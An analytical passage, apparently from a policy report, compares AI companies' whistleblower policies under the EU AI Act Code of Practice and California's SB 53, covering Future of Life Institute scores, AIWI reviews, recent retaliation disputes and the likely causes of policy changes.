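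OpenAI changed its confidentiality terms after the 2024 dispute over its lifelong non-disparagement agreements. It told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where the company and the employee agree not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict some public disclosures, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Under these terms, an employee is much safer reporting to the AI Office than giving an interview.

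OpenAI's documents on the Code contain little about whistleblowing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the Framework it maintains under the Code. It covers risk assessment, security, incidents and the allocation of responsibility, including oversight by the Irish subsidiary's board. It mentions "employee escalation" as one way of detecting incidents, but has no passage on risk culture, whistleblowing or retaliation.

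OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, just before enforcement began, describes how the company's practices fit with the Code. It lists safeguards, model reporting, security, incident response and outside expertise. OpenAI again leaves out Measure 8.3, although the published policy would have been good evidence for indicator 6.

The full Framework may contain things that the public summary omits, so the AI Office may know more. If the full version adds nothing relevant, OpenAI has neither described how it promotes a healthy risk culture, as the better reading of Measure 1.1 requires, nor made non-retaliation part of its Framework. OpenAI promises a remediation plan if its yearly assessment finds that it has not adhered to the Code, but without a rule on retaliation in the Framework, a retaliatory dismissal would not clearly count as a failure to adhere.

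### Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for catastrophic risks. AIWI points out in a review that the document is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that unpublished policies cover violations of law and other misconduct. According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, but research partners and evaluation firms also seem able to use it. People can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX.

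Because the whistleblower policy is tied to the RSP, Anthropic can change what staff can report by changing the RSP. The Institute's reviewers criticised version 3.0 for weakening earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic then aligned its whistleblower policy with that version. An engineer who thought the company should have paused under the old rules may no longer have a violation to report, even if the danger is the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so staff also need to check which version applies.

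In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic describes wider protection, saying that its rules cover credible safety concerns where no specific policy has been violated, as well as misleading statements to regulators about what its models can do. This protection presumably comes from the internal policy, which Anthropic describes as covering potential violations of law, company policies and its standards. An employee can check that policy, but a former employee or a contractor without access to it may have to rely on Anthropic's description.

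The February 2026 update added a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. This is an improvement because someone who sees a doubtful test result can find out whether it matters before accusing anyone.

Anthropic also told the Institute that its employment, separation and settlement agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. The company had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, a year before the Code.

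### Google, xAI and Mistral

Google publishes a Code of Conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, which applies to employees and to what Google calls its extended workforce. It does not publish its whistleblower policy, but it gave the Future of Life Institute more details in a survey, and these are the main reason for its high scores. The Institute gave Google 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, compared with 5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic. Google scored only 2 for how easily people can find the policy.

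Google's survey answers are public, so an employee could quote them in a dispute. But an answer to a non-profit's questionnaire is weaker than a policy addressed to staff, which a court may treat as part of the employment contract.

xAI's policy is also private. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked why, xAI replied that it "only applies to xAI employees". That could explain why the company does not put it on a website, but it also suggests that contractors have no protection under it. Indicator 7 covers them. xAI later gave the Institute some details on confidentiality, retaliation and the independence of investigations. It did not return the 2026 survey, so the latest scores rest on its older answers.

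Mistral states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for users to report potential issues or fraud. The Institute found no public version of the policy. The French law implementing the Whistleblower Directive requires Mistral, a French company with well over 50 workers, to have internal reporting channels. Its very low score therefore reflects how little it discloses. Its staff in France may be better protected in court than an OpenAI engineer in California, although OpenAI has a much higher score.

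### Meta as a comparison

Meta's whistleblowing rules score better than those of two signatories, xAI and Mistral. Meta has a private Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which it summarises in its public Code of Conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute that the policy protects contractors, former employees, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers. Meta was the only company to score any points for training staff to use the system.

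Meta is developing a further procedure for AI risks that will let employees report confidentially or anonymously if the company departs from its safety framework, or if its work creates a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. All reports will go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is a weakness, because the Chief AI Officer may also be responsible for the launch that a report would delay.

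### How outside assessors rate the policies

The Institute's staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. They based the points on the Whistleblower Directive, an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and additional criteria for AI. If they found no information on a point, they gave it a 0. A panel of seven outside experts then graded each company's overall governance, including its legal structure and its record with whistleblowers.

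| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions on AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Governance grade | B | C- | C | D+ | F | F |

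The differences among the top three are too small to rely on. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets the company and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. With a 10 on that point, OpenAI's average would rise to 5.6, level with Google's. OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy sets those deadlines only for misconduct. If OpenAI scored 0 there because the deadlines do not apply to safety concerns, its corrected average would fall from 5.6 to about 4.8.

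OpenAI also scored 0 for protecting people who report AI risks to regulators and specialised AI safety bodies, which is partly fair. OpenAI's policy protects reports to any government body that enforces the law or has legal authority to receive them, including the AI Office. It may not protect reports to the UK AI Security Institute, which has no such powers.

The zeros for quality checks are more informative because every signatory in the table has one. The Institute found no outside audits and no regular figures on how long investigations take, how many reporters suffer retaliation or how satisfied reporters are. The published policies describe reporting channels, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses them or what the company does with the reports. Indicator 5 concerns these questions, and Microsoft's yearly statistics suggest that a large technology company can publish at least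 some of this information.

The Institute's criterion on reporting culture also includes a standard that Measure 8.3 lacks. The Institute expects at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. A signatory could adopt the same threshold for indicator 4.

AIWI reviews the policies to advise people who may have to use them. In its review of OpenAI's policy, it warns that American technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will, whatever their policies promise. It advises insiders to consider whether senior managers already know about the problem, whether a report would conflict with the company's commercial interests, and how the company has treated people who reported problems before.

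AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that internal reporting may therefore increase the risk of retaliation. The figure does not establish this, because most people report internally first. If 1,000 people reported internally, 100 went to an authority, and 5% of each group suffered retaliation, internal reporters would make up 50 of the 55 cases, or 91%, even though both routes were equally risky. The advice to prepare before reporting is still sound.

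### Disputes since July 2025

The Future of Life Institute recorded no known retaliation cases at Anthropic or Mistral up to June 2026. It recorded two AI-related disputes at OpenAI and Google.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The Institute does not report a lawsuit. Neither the timing nor the company's explanation settles whether OpenAI dismissed her for her objection. Indicator 7 would be of little use to her in any case, because she raised her objection inside the company and erotic chatbot conversations are hard to describe as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

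OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, who deny mishandling sensitive information, is closer to the subject of the Code because safety researchers are among the people most likely to know about systemic risks. The assessment under indicator 7 would depend mainly on whether the researchers had given an authority information about such a risk.

A former Google DeepMind AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has brought an unfair dismissal claim before a UK employment tribunal. He alleges that Google dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for expressing his opinions. The Institute had recorded no decision in the case by June 2026. The Code would probably not help him either, because he protested to his employer, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

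The best-documented case of silencing is at Meta, though it does not mainly concern AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, faces fines for disparaging the company, and an emergency ruling in private arbitration forbids her to promote her memoir, *Careless People*. In June 2026, her lawyer said he could not promote the book either. The Institute's report concludes that Meta's enforcement of her non-disparagement agreement undermines a reasonable written policy, and recommends that the company make its culture match its rules.

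In July 2025, xAI insiders leaked documents about Project Skippy to the press instead of using the company's channels. For the project, xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. The insiders were worried about how the company might use the recordings. xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025, and the Institute does not report any retaliation.

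These cases are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Google has far more employees than Mistral, so it would have more disputes even if both treated people equally well. Workers who settle quietly or never dare to report do not appear in the record. None of the accounts describes a signatory punishing someone for reporting a systemic risk to an authority, so no public case has yet tested indicator 7.

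### What caused the changes

Companies have become more open about whistleblowing since the Code appeared. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only one of these companies with a public policy. Anthropic has since published one, OpenAI has revised its own, and Meta has started work on a procedure for AI risks.

The Code could have contributed to all of this, but California's SB 53 could also explain it. METR lists whistleblower protections among the subjects of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, and SB 53 covers them too, so a company can revise its policy once with both in mind. The best evidence for separating their effects is the wording of the documents, the dates, and what Meta did without signing the Code.

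The wording and date of OpenAI's revised policy suggest that it was a response to California's SB 53. The policy is dated 11 days after the law took effect, names it, and explains how to report violations of it to the Attorney General. The appendix for Europe refers to the Whistleblower Directive. Neither the main policy nor the appendix mentions the Code, although OpenAI had signed it months before.

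Meta's planned procedure is even clearer evidence of SB 53's influence. It covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the law's wording. SB 53 also requires an internal channel for anonymous reports, and Meta is building one. Meta refused to sign the Code, so the procedure cannot be the result of a commitment under it.

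Anthropic's case is more mixed. It published its policy after AIWI had started a public campaign for AI companies to do so, and around the time SB 53 became a concern for all large developers. In December 2025, Anthropic said that it had endorsed SB 53 and counted whistleblower protections among the law's strengths. The company attributes the February 2026 update to its policy partly to the new version of its RSP, which is therefore the best-supported cause of the update.

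Other improvements came too early for the Code to have caused them. OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline in April 2024 and had a public whistleblowing policy by October 2024, nine months before the Code's final text. OpenAI also changed its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and Anthropic renounced such clauses the same year.

Outside scrutiny has probably had some effect too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the Institute's Index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Tegmark has an interest in the Index's success, and Google still has not published the policy, but it did answer the Institute's questions. Meta also did so in 2026, after being the only American company to refuse in the previous round.

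The companies have not claimed that the Code changed much. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing reinforced many of its existing safety and transparency measures. Anthropic described the Code's principles as values it had long championed. Both had reasons to present themselves as already responsible, but *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could already compare existing company practices with the Code's safety and security measures in the month the Code was published.

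The Code has influenced how at least one signatory organises itself. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly as the public summary the Code calls for, and gave its Irish board oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. These changes concern parts of the Code with more specific requirements, such as the allocation of responsibility under Measure 8.1, rather than whistleblowing.

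Measure 8.3 may also have had effects that outsiders cannot see, such as a yearly email to staff or a passage in a confidential Framework. The measure has an indirect influence through the Institute, which quotes its wording on whistleblower policies next to the assessment of each company's record. But xAI and Mistral have published no policy since signing, so the measure has evidently not been enough to make every signatory publish one.

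Even a yearly email would be ambiguous evidence that a signatory was following the Code, because California's SB 53 lets developers inform covered employees of their rights through a yearly written notice. It would be much harder to attribute the notice to SB 53 if it also went to contractors and staff in Europe, explained that they could report systemic risks even when nobody had broken a rule, and linked to the AI Office's tool.
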